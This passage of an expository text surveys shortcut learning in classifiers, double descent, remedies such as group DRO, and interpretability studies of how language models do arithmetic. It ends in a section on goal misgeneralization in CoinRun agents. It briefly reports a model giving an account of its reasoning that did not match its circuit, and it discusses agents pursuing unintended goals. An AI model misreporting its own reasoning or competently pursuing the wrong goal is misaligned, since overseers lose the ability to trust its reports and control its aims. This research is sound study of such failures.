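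Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in chest X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the picture. This helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others.

A classifier that recognizes only which hospital a scan came from can appear to detect pneumonia. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 40% of the scans from one show pneumonia but only 5% from the other. The classifier would rank a random pneumonia scan above a random healthy one 75% of the time, counting ties as half. On scans from a third hospital, it would do no better than chance.

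### How newer models do

ResNet50 is an old network, and its score on Waterbirds doesn't measure what AI can do now, but recent studies have found the same kind of failure. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that classifiers trained in the standard way still exploited strong incidental patterns and did poorly on the groups where those patterns didn't hold. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) examined ResNets and vision transformers, a newer design, and found groups of images with shortcuts in both. Its data sets included Waterbirds and chest X-rays.

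Language models have similar trouble with text. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They then swapped a single word giving the patient's gender. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and changed most often for hypertension. The researchers count every change as an error because the medical evidence stayed the same.

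These studies used either networks trained for one task or language models that are small by 2026 standards. The largest general models have learned from far more varied pictures and may do much better on birds shown against unusual backgrounds, but these studies can't show whether they do. Scale and varied training data did not stop the 2026 robot models from following the towel.

### Why networks learn the easy feature

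Simplicity bias is part of the explanation. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two categories using that feature alone. In their example of telling white swans from bears, color needs only one straight cut and fails only on polar bears, while shape needs a complicated boundary but gets nearly everything right.

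In one experiment, researchers trained four standard networks on 50,000 images, each showing either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Either half of the image was enough to give the answer. The researchers then shuffled one half at a time across the images. The networks did no better than chance when the digits were shuffled, but shuffling the vehicles changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. Yet one of the networks could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on the vehicles alone. In artificial data, networks relied entirely on one simple feature even when 249 complex ones were just as accurate.

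Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature right only 95% of the time, while each complex feature was always right. Networks trained on both kinds scored about 95% on new data, but networks trained without the simple feature scored 100%. So simplicity bias can lower accuracy even when conditions stay the same and the training sample is large enough to learn the better rule. Trying many training settings did not fix this.

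The experiments use artificial pictures because their features are easy to name. Researchers have no general, rigorous definition of a feature, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. The strength of the bias is harder to measure in ordinary photographs.

How easily a network can extract a feature from its input also affects how much the network relies on it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this ease *availability* and distinguish it from *predictivity*, how reliably the feature indicates the right answer. They built data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was right 85% of the time but 64 times as strong in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible statistical rule would, and this bias was greater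 in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it.

Their theory gives a rough exchange rate between the two properties. Let $a$ be a feature's strength in the input, and $\mu$ the distance of each category's average from the dividing line, in standard deviations. An idealized two-layer network with the common ReLU nonlinearity is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when feature 1 is both the stronger one and

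$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$. The less accurate feature therefore has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as strong as the other. A feature that is right only 70% of the time would have to be 2.4 times as strong as the 90% feature. The theory rests on several approximations, and it predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

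Backgrounds are easy for networks to extract partly because they cover so much of the picture. When Hermann and colleagues made the birds in Waterbirds larger, removed patches of the background or took away its color, networks did better on birds shown against the wrong habitat. In simpler pictures, each containing a circle and a square, a network relied too much on the larger shape, even if that shape's color predicted the label less accurately.

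### Networks that fit everything

ResNet50 fitted all 4,795 training pictures perfectly and still got 97.3% of new ones right. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls this combination of zero training error and good prediction *benign overfitting*. The result is at odds with the usual defense of simple rules, which is that complicated ones fit the noise in a small sample.

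Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed how that can happen. They trained models of increasing size on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits. The error on new pictures first fell, then rose, as in the example of London's temperatures. It peaked at 10,000 features, just enough to fit every training picture exactly, where the model had no predictive ability. As the researchers kept adding features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern *double descent*.

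At the peak, the model has essentially one way to fit the data, even if that fit is contorted. A larger model can fit it in many ways, and the training method used here selects the fit with the smallest weights, which tends to be smooth. Belkin and colleagues fitted two curves through the same ten points. The curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother than the one with 40, and the scaled size of its weights was 159, compared with 695.

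Linear regression shows the same pattern in a formula. Take $n$ training examples with $d$ independent, normally distributed features of equal strength, and give the answers random noise with a variance of 1. If several sets of weights fit perfectly, choose the smallest. The noise then adds an expected squared error to each prediction of

$$\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \text{ for } d<n-1, \qquad \frac{n}{d-n-1}\ \text{ for } d>n+1.$$

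With 100 examples, the error is:

| Features | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 0.11 | 1.02 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 1.01 | 0.11 |

A model with 1,000 features is as steady against noise as one with 10, but its weights are biased toward zero. Averaged over all samples, they are only $n/d$ of the true weights, a tenth here. The large model will therefore predict well only if small weights suit the problem, for example because a few strong features carry most of the information.

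Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this is peculiar to neural networks and traces double descent back to at least 1989. His main example is a polynomial with many terms and the penalty

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma>1,$$

which makes each higher power more expensive than the last. The model can fit almost anything, but it uses the complicated terms only when the data require them. In his tests, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty of this kind did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial, whatever the sample size. He calls this a *soft inductive bias*, since it favors some solutions without ruling any out, and considers "trade-off" a misnomer because a model can have low bias and low variance at once.

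The bias-variance account of simple rules still holds, but in a weaker form. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) cites experiments that found no trade-off between bias and variance in deep networks, and some of these networks' variance comes from sources other than noise in the answers. The amount of information a method uses therefore doesn't determine its variance. Belkin and colleagues cite Gigerenzer and Brighton for the idea that the older, U-shaped error curve also describes human decisions. Take-the-best still succeeds on small samples, but a learner can also get steady predictions without ignoring cues, by using them all and favoring simple combinations without requiring them. This is close to what Parpart and colleagues found to work best.

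Double descent also concerns only robustness to noise. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that when they gave rare groups extra weight in training, larger models had lower average error but higher error on the worst group. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and more than 60% for networks large enough to fit every picture. On Waterbirds, where they varied only the size of a layer added to a fixed network, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a small model and 42.4% for models that fitted every picture. Without the extra weight, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

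They explain this by how much a network has to memorize. Suppose the background matches the bird in 2,700 of 3,000 training pictures. A network that goes by background must memorize the other 300. If the bird is hard to identify in 600 pictures, a network that goes by the bird must memorize those 600. A small network can't memorize either set, and the extra weight on the mismatched pictures penalizes it for relying on the background. A large network can fit every picture with either rule, and training tends toward the one that requires less memorizing, which here is the background rule. In simulations, the harm disappeared when the groups were equally large.

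### When the background is evidence

Using the background is often reasonable. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of waterbirds but only 5% of landbirds appear over water. If a bird is too blurred to recognize but has water behind it, there is a 95% chance that it is a waterbird. A classifier that ignored the water would have to guess. Because the best statistical rule also makes some use of a shortcut, Hermann and colleagues measured how much more networks relied on the shortcut than that rule would.

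A background can improve predictions even when it adds no information to a clear view of the object. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, on data where the answer depends only on a core feature, which is correlated with a background feature. They proved that the penalty with the lowest error on test data from the same distribution as the training data also makes the model rely on the background, and that around this value, a stronger penalty increases that reliance.

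A case with only two features shows the mechanism. Let the core feature $x$ and the background $b$ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\alpha$, and let the true weights be 1 and 0. With a penalty of strength $\tau$ on the squared weights, the best weights are

$$w_x=\frac{1+\tau-\alpha^2}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2},\qquad w_b=\frac{\alpha\tau}{(1+\tau)^2-\alpha^2}.$$

Without a penalty, the background gets no weight. With $\alpha=0.9$ and $\tau=0.5$, the core feature gets a weight of 0.48 and the background 0.31, because the penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large weight. If $x$ and $b$ are both 1, the prediction is 0.79. If the background changes to −1 while $x$ stays at 1, the prediction drops to 0.17.

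This connects shortcuts to the argument for simple rules. Ridge regression accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance, and part of that bias is reliance on the background. This trade is worthwhile as long as conditions stay the same. Bombari and Mondelli's proof covers only linear models with normally distributed data, but their experiments on colored digits and small photographs agreed with it.

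On Waterbirds, the best-known remedy for the shortcut, described below, lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 96.6% and raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 84.6%. If the mix of pictures never changes, the remedy leaves the average user slightly worse off. But if waterbirds on land are the worst group for both networks and become more common, while accuracy on the other pictures stays the same, the remedy gives the better average once these birds make up about 4% of the pictures instead of 1.2%. This may not matter much for a bird-watching app. It could matter more for a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier trained elsewhere, because all its patients may belong to a group that was rare or absent in training.

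### Reweighting, retraining and editing

The simplest remedy is to make rare groups count for more. In *reweighting*, each picture's error counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so a waterbird on land gets about 86 times the weight it would have if every picture counted equally and the groups were not balanced. *Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimization), the method in the 2019 paper, instead lowers the error of whichever group currently has the highest:

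$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \text{average error on group } g.$$

Both need someone to label the background of every training picture. They also have little effect once a large network fits all the training pictures, because the error is then close to zero in every group and there is hardly anything left to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly, either by making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual or by ending training early.

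| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The strong penalty helped only when combined with group DRO. By itself, it made performance on the worst group far worse. Bombari and Mondelli's result would suggest this, because a network that can't fit every picture fails first on the rare ones. On the celebrity photographs, group DRO with the usual penalty did not help.

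Discarding training data can also work. The 2020 paper found that large models did much better on the worst group when the researchers cut the common groups to the size of the rarest than when they gave the rare groups extra weight. A balanced version of Waterbirds has 56 pictures in each of the four groups, or 224 in all, which is less than 5% of the original. Half of the pictures then have mismatched backgrounds, so a network that relies on background gets only half of them right and would have to memorize the rest.

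In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed *last-layer retraining*, a method that takes less computation. The developer trains a network normally, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits that layer again on balanced groups. Earlier layers turn the picture into features and the last layer weighs them, so retraining it can help only if the network has already learned the bird's features but gives them too little weight. The digit-and-vehicle experiment doesn't show whether networks more often underweight such features or fail to learn them, since a network whose answers ignore the vehicle may still represent it internally.

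Researchers can also test whether a network relies on the background by changing it while leaving the bird alone, and the same edits can serve as a remedy. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used image generators to make training pictures without the shortcut, and other work in which masking the background improved performance under changed conditions. The paper applies masking to robot models. Masking requires the developer to know that the background is irrelevant, but when a bird is blurred, the background can help identify it.

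All these methods protect against the particular mismatch the developer anticipated. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the rare group, for example by altering which bird species it contained. Most existing methods then had much lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. One that had slightly outperformed the paper's own method on the original data dropped by about 35%.

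### Shortcuts that nobody has labeled

Researchers could label the background only after someone suspected that it was a shortcut. Several methods try to avoid this step, for instance by treating the examples a first network gets wrong as the rare group. This may help the network, but it doesn't identify the shortcut.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text. In one of its tasks, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads examples without their answers and proposes surface patterns, such as whether the word "never" appears, each written as a small program that returns true or false. The method keeps patterns that correlate with an answer in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and the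 pattern counts as a shortcut only if the classifier becomes less likely to give the associated answer. Finally, the same programs sort the training data into groups for last-layer retraining.

The editing step matters because the network may not use every pattern in the data. BERT, an older language network, relied on nine of ten candidate patterns, while the related RoBERTa relied on six after learning from the same data. On a sentiment task, the method found patterns in the data but none that the classifier used. Retraining improved accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test designed to make word-overlap shortcuts fail. In detecting toxic comments, the automatic groups matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labeled groups. The search can find only patterns that a language model proposes and can write as a short program, so it suits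 words better than textures.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* sorts images by which regions contribute to a shortcut. People can then inspect the groups with the most errors. Averaging maps of these regions over a whole data set can hide a shortcut that affects only some images, such as a metal token in the corner of scans from one hospital.

Sakib and colleagues tried to correct the medical language model without identifying the shortcut. Their method compares which answer the model favors at an early layer and at the last one. If the preference has grown, the method reinforces it, and if the two layers favor different answers, it leaves the answer unchanged. If an early "yes" has not grown stronger by the last layer, it pushes the answer toward "no". This fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and broke 1.3% of its correct answers. Asking the model to reason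 step by step fixed 35.7% of the errors but broke 47.5% of the correct answers. The correction also made the model less sensitive to the patient's gender, though swapping the gender word still changed 38.0% of its answers about hypertension, down from 53.5%.

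## How language models do arithmetic

Editing pictures or sentences can reveal which features a network relies on, but researchers have to examine its internal computations to learn how it gets from those features to an answer. Arithmetic suits this work because every problem has one right answer and new problems are easy to make. Researchers mainly disagree about whether language models add by a general procedure, as a child does with column addition, or by a collection of partial rules.

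A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or numbers, and gives every possible next token a probability. It computes these probabilities in a stack of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from one token's position to another, and *neurons*, small units that each respond to some pattern, change the information stored at a position.

### Swapping parts between two problems

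In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each operand and each answer is a single token.

To find the components that matter, they used *activation patching*. They ran the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the output of every component. Then they ran "226 − 68 =" but replaced the output of one component with the recorded one. If this makes the model less likely to answer 158, or more likely to answer 38, the component matters. Let $r$ be the right answer and $r'$ the answer to the other problem, and let $P$ and $P^*$ be the probabilities before and after the swap. The effect is

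$$E=\frac12\left[\frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right].$$

A swap that doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158 has an effect of 1.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. To test whether these components were enough, researchers replaced the output of every other component with its average over all the arithmetic problems. The remaining components, called the *circuit*, kept 96% of the model's performance. The later layers needed only about 200 neurons each, or 1.5%.

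### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted when each of these neurons was active and which answers it favored. They matched 91% of the neurons to at least one simple rule.

| Type of rule | When an example neuron is active | Answers it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Range | the sum is between about 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253 |
| Remainder | the difference is divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
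| Digit pattern | the sum has 6 as its tens digit | 164, 163, 464 |
| Identical numbers | a number is subtracted from itself | 0 |

A *heuristic circuit* is a set of components that carries out a partial rule of this kind. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example by activating when it is even, and pass that information to later layers.

For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 possible answers. Other rules could narrow these down to one. Suppose, in a simplified version of the problem, that the model has three rules, for the range, the last digit and the tens digit, and that each adds 5 points to every answer it favors.

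| Answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 168 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 150 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 258 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 38 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A language model gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. The answer 158 gets 87% of the probability across all answers from 0 to 999, although every rule favors at least 31 answers. Switching off the tens-digit rule leaves 158 tied with 168 and 178 at about 26% each. The method resembles tallying more than take-the-best, since every rule that applies contributes to the score.

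The real model behaved much like this when the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule. On problems the rule applied to, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The researchers also used only the numbers in a problem to work out which rules applied, then switched off neurons for those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer chosen this way brought accuracy close to zero.

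Llama3-8B had slightly more neurons with applicable rules, on average, for the problems it got wrong than for the ones it got right. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons together added less to the right answer's score.

The circuit is also not a memorized table of answers. The researchers' circuit for addition has 3,200 of these later-layer neurons, but there are 90,601 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 300. With numbers in that range, Llama3-8B got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right.

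### Addition by rotation

Some much smaller networks have learned a general procedure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 is 2 more than 12.

The networks learned to treat numbers as rotations. With $P$ positions on the clock, a number $a$ becomes the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a whole multiple of $2\pi/P$. The network combines two angles using identities such as

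$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. With 113 positions and the slowest rotation, though, the answers on either side score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so a little noise could tip the choice. Faster rotations separate neighbors better but confuse some distant answers. The networks therefore used several speeds at once and added up the scores, between three and eight speeds according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

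These networks also showed *grokking*, or delayed generalization. A network gets all its training problems right early but fails on new ones until, after much more training, it quite suddenly gets those right too. Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was gradual. It first memorized the training problems, then built the rotation circuit alongside the memorized answers, and finally removed the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the jump comes late because noise from the memorized answers drowns out the general procedure until that final cleanup. A test score can therefore stay flat while a network is learning a better rule.

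Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar replacement in saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training and did not find one. The heuristics already accounted for most of the model's performance at the earliest stage when it was decent at arithmetic, and the final set built up steadily from there. A general procedure may help a network trained only on modular addition more than one trained on ordinary text, where sums appear only occasionally.

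Large language models do seem to use rotations, however. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ as a point on a *helix*, which combines a straight line with circles of different periods $T$:

$$\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Big],\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

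A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even. To add 36 and 59, the model rotates by both amounts on every circle. On the circle with period 10, 6 plus 9 is 15, which has the same position as 5, so the last digit of the sum is 5.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers patched in a version of a number built only from these nine quantities. This had 86% of the effect of patching in the model's full representation, while a polynomial with the same number of terms had 37%. But they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into the helix of the sum. The helix also explained less in Llama3.1-8B, and they say rotation may be one of several methods a model uses together.

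### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's neurons with a larger set of more interpretable units, called features, and followed the connections between them. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

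When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is how people explain addition in its training text, but the researchers found no such steps in the circuit.

The last-digit feature was also active in text where no sum was written out. It helped the model predict the end times of astronomical observations, and the publication year of a journal article from its volume number. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

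These traces are hypotheses about the model, because the replacement features reproduce it imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published come from these successes.

### One circuit at several levels

These accounts overlap. A neuron that is active when a sum is even counts as a remainder rule in Nikankin's account and as part of the circle with period 2 in Kantamneni and Tegmark's. Claude's last-digit path has the same function as the circle with period 10, and its rough path has the same function as the range rules. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that single neurons of Llama 3.1 8B contain the same kinds of features for the ones and tens digits of a sum that Anthropic had traced.

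*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence connecting the levels. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.2% of that layer, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron pushes in its own direction on the circle, and the sum of these pushes points to the correct remainder.

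The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched this intermediate result into an ordinary sum, the model output 14.

For addition, describing the rules as independent is incomplete, because the neurons in a group work together and no single one determines the remainder. Nikankin's experiments could not have detected this, since switching off parts of a coordinated procedure would also hurt exactly the problems those parts serve. Rotation also doesn't explain everything. Nikankin's list includes remainders after division by numbers such as 3, 7 and 13, which don't belong to any of the base-10 circles, and roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not shared with the other operations. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whole-number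 division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose statistical summary of the same data.

Researchers also disagree about what to call such a circuit. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats the shared addition circuit as the kind of sound mechanism that would justify saying a model understands something. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) stresses that a model can represent remainders well and still fail to add longer numbers. Both can be right, because the circuit works across different subjects but not across numbers of different lengths.

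Feucht and colleagues saw a sign of this limit when they patched the sum 14 into another problem. The probability of 114 also rose, sometimes above that of 14. All six periods divide 100 evenly, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle. Unlike calculations with months and hours, longer sums need the hundreds digit.

### Longer numbers

Combining a rough sum with an exact last digit gives the right answer only if the rough sum is off by less than 5. That means an error under 5% for a sum near 100, but under 0.0005% for a sum near a million. A model therefore has to build long answers piece by piece, usually from the left, so it must determine whether the columns to the right will produce a carry before it writes their digits.

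*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down, with some noise. In 347 + 152, the tens and ones columns each add up to 9, so the carry into the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, which rounds down to 0 and gives the correct answer, 499. Noise of just over 0.01 would push the carry to 1 and change the answer to 599.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found mistakes of this sort in the leading models of 2025. They asked the models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of error explained 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models either lined up the digits of the two numbers wrongly or mishandled a *close carry*, where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10.

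Close-carry errors looked largely independent, so a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$ would correctly add a sum containing $n$ close carries with probability $(1-p)^n$. About one column in five has a close carry, so a model that misses 1% of them would get about 96% of 20-digit sums right but only 82% of 100-digit sums.

GPT-5 was also more accurate when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold up to three digits, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. Column addition works the same way at any length, so this pattern suggests that the model uses rules that depend on how the text is split into tokens.

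Errors in multiplication can show which partial rules worked and which failed. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small open models on almost 17,000 products. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, against 44% expected by chance. The model apparently got the size and parity right but not the exact digit. The parity pattern was weaker in two related models and absent in Llama and Gemma models of similar size, so it does not hold for language models in general.

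What a model learns also depends on its training. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes small models, with two to 12 layers, that got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right after standard training. They had settled into a local optimum, where any small change to the weights makes the results worse, even though a much better solution exists. This resembles a competency trap. When the team also trained a two-layer model to predict the running totals at each step, its accuracy rose to 99%. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model developed an explicit representation of the carry once the researchers put a space before each digit of the answer. According to the paper, this is consistent with the bag of heuristics, because ordinary training text never forced large models to carry systematically.

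### How current models do

The newest models make few of these mistakes. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 220 problems, which were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with two to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. These three models made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits.

These models had room to write out long intermediate steps, which turns a long sum into many short ones that even a limited set of rules can handle. But some models now also do well without writing out steps. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right when it answered directly, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 65.7%. In June 2026, an informal test called *LLM Mental Math* found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got every multiplication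 right, up to nine digits by nine digits. No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025.

The circuit studies described above used far weaker models, so they can't show whether the newest ones have learned a general procedure or only a larger and more precise set of partial rules. High scores can't show this either, because a model can solve every problem in a sample and still fail on a longer problem.

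Mohsenvand's system shows one way to make limited rules work on numbers of any length. It uses the very small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to do arithmetic on a digital sheet. At each step, the model receives a view of only three cells, such as two digits and a carry, and outputs a digit, a new carry and the next operation. An ordinary program lays out the problem, moves the view and writes down the results. There are only 2,446 possible views, and Mohsenvand proved that the model is exact on numbers of every length if and only if it is right on every view the program can present. Before training, the model was right on 12 views. After training, it was right on all 2,446 and solved all 220 problems.

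The rules generalize here because they cover every case that comes up in the program. Mohsenvand also proved that this guarantee disappears if each step can read the earlier steps, as happens when a language model writes out its reasoning. No finite set of tests can then show that every longer run will be correct.

### Orbits and board games

Nikankin and colleagues cite separate work from 2024 that found a bag of heuristics in a model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. They point out that heuristics could be enough for that task, whereas no heuristic is likely to cover every possible sum. Sums are harder to cover because numbers can always get longer, while an Othello board has a fixed size.

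A model can predict well without learning the law or rules behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for this in models trained on orbits, movement through a lattice and Othello games. Kepler could describe the paths of the planets, but Newton's laws also give the forces on them and apply to other moving bodies. The researchers gave each trained model a little data from a new task and examined how it extended that data to new cases. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extend the data in line with the forces. The orbit models predicted orbits well but did not extend the new data in this way.

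In Othello, models tended to treat two positions alike if they allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces on the board differed. Training had only required the models to predict legal moves, so the set of legal moves had become a proxy for the board. That proxy works for naming a legal move, but it could mislead a model that has to count the pieces.

Models that did better on these tests also did better when trained further on tasks that depend on the underlying law. But failing the tests does not prove that the network lacks the law. A model may represent the board without using it for the new task, just as the retrained robot models still encoded the visual cue but had largely stopped using it.

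## Agents that learn the wrong goal or the wrong cue

The Othello models only had to name a legal move, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning takes many actions in a row. It can perform each action well and still reach the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the best-known example, using a simple video game called CoinRun.

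### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Nothing else earns points. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

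The agents still collected some coins, because a coin often lies on the way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 56%. Without the baseline, the 59% could be mistaken for evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek the coin. Even the small gap may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

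Langosco's team also placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. This is surprising because those levels add so little reward for seeking the coin. If an agent that always ran to the end got 59% of the randomly placed coins, it would miss the coin in only about 0.8% of its training levels. In Waterbirds, a similarly small share of waterbirds on land did not stop the network from relying on the background. The number of exceptions may explain part of the difference. A large network can memorize a few dozen pictures, but 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000, and the agent sees each one from many positions.

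In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A similar change worked less well in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. The agent learned to go to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

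### Keeping the skill and pursuing another goal

The coin agents kept their skills in the new levels but used them for a goal their designers did not intend, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. Langosco and colleagues argue that this may be more dangerous than a failure of skill, such as falling into lava or getting stuck. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

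To separate the two failures formally, they compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Either the agent was aiming for some reward $R$, or it was following a fixed set of reactions $d$ without aiming for anything. Averaging over all the candidates of each kind gives

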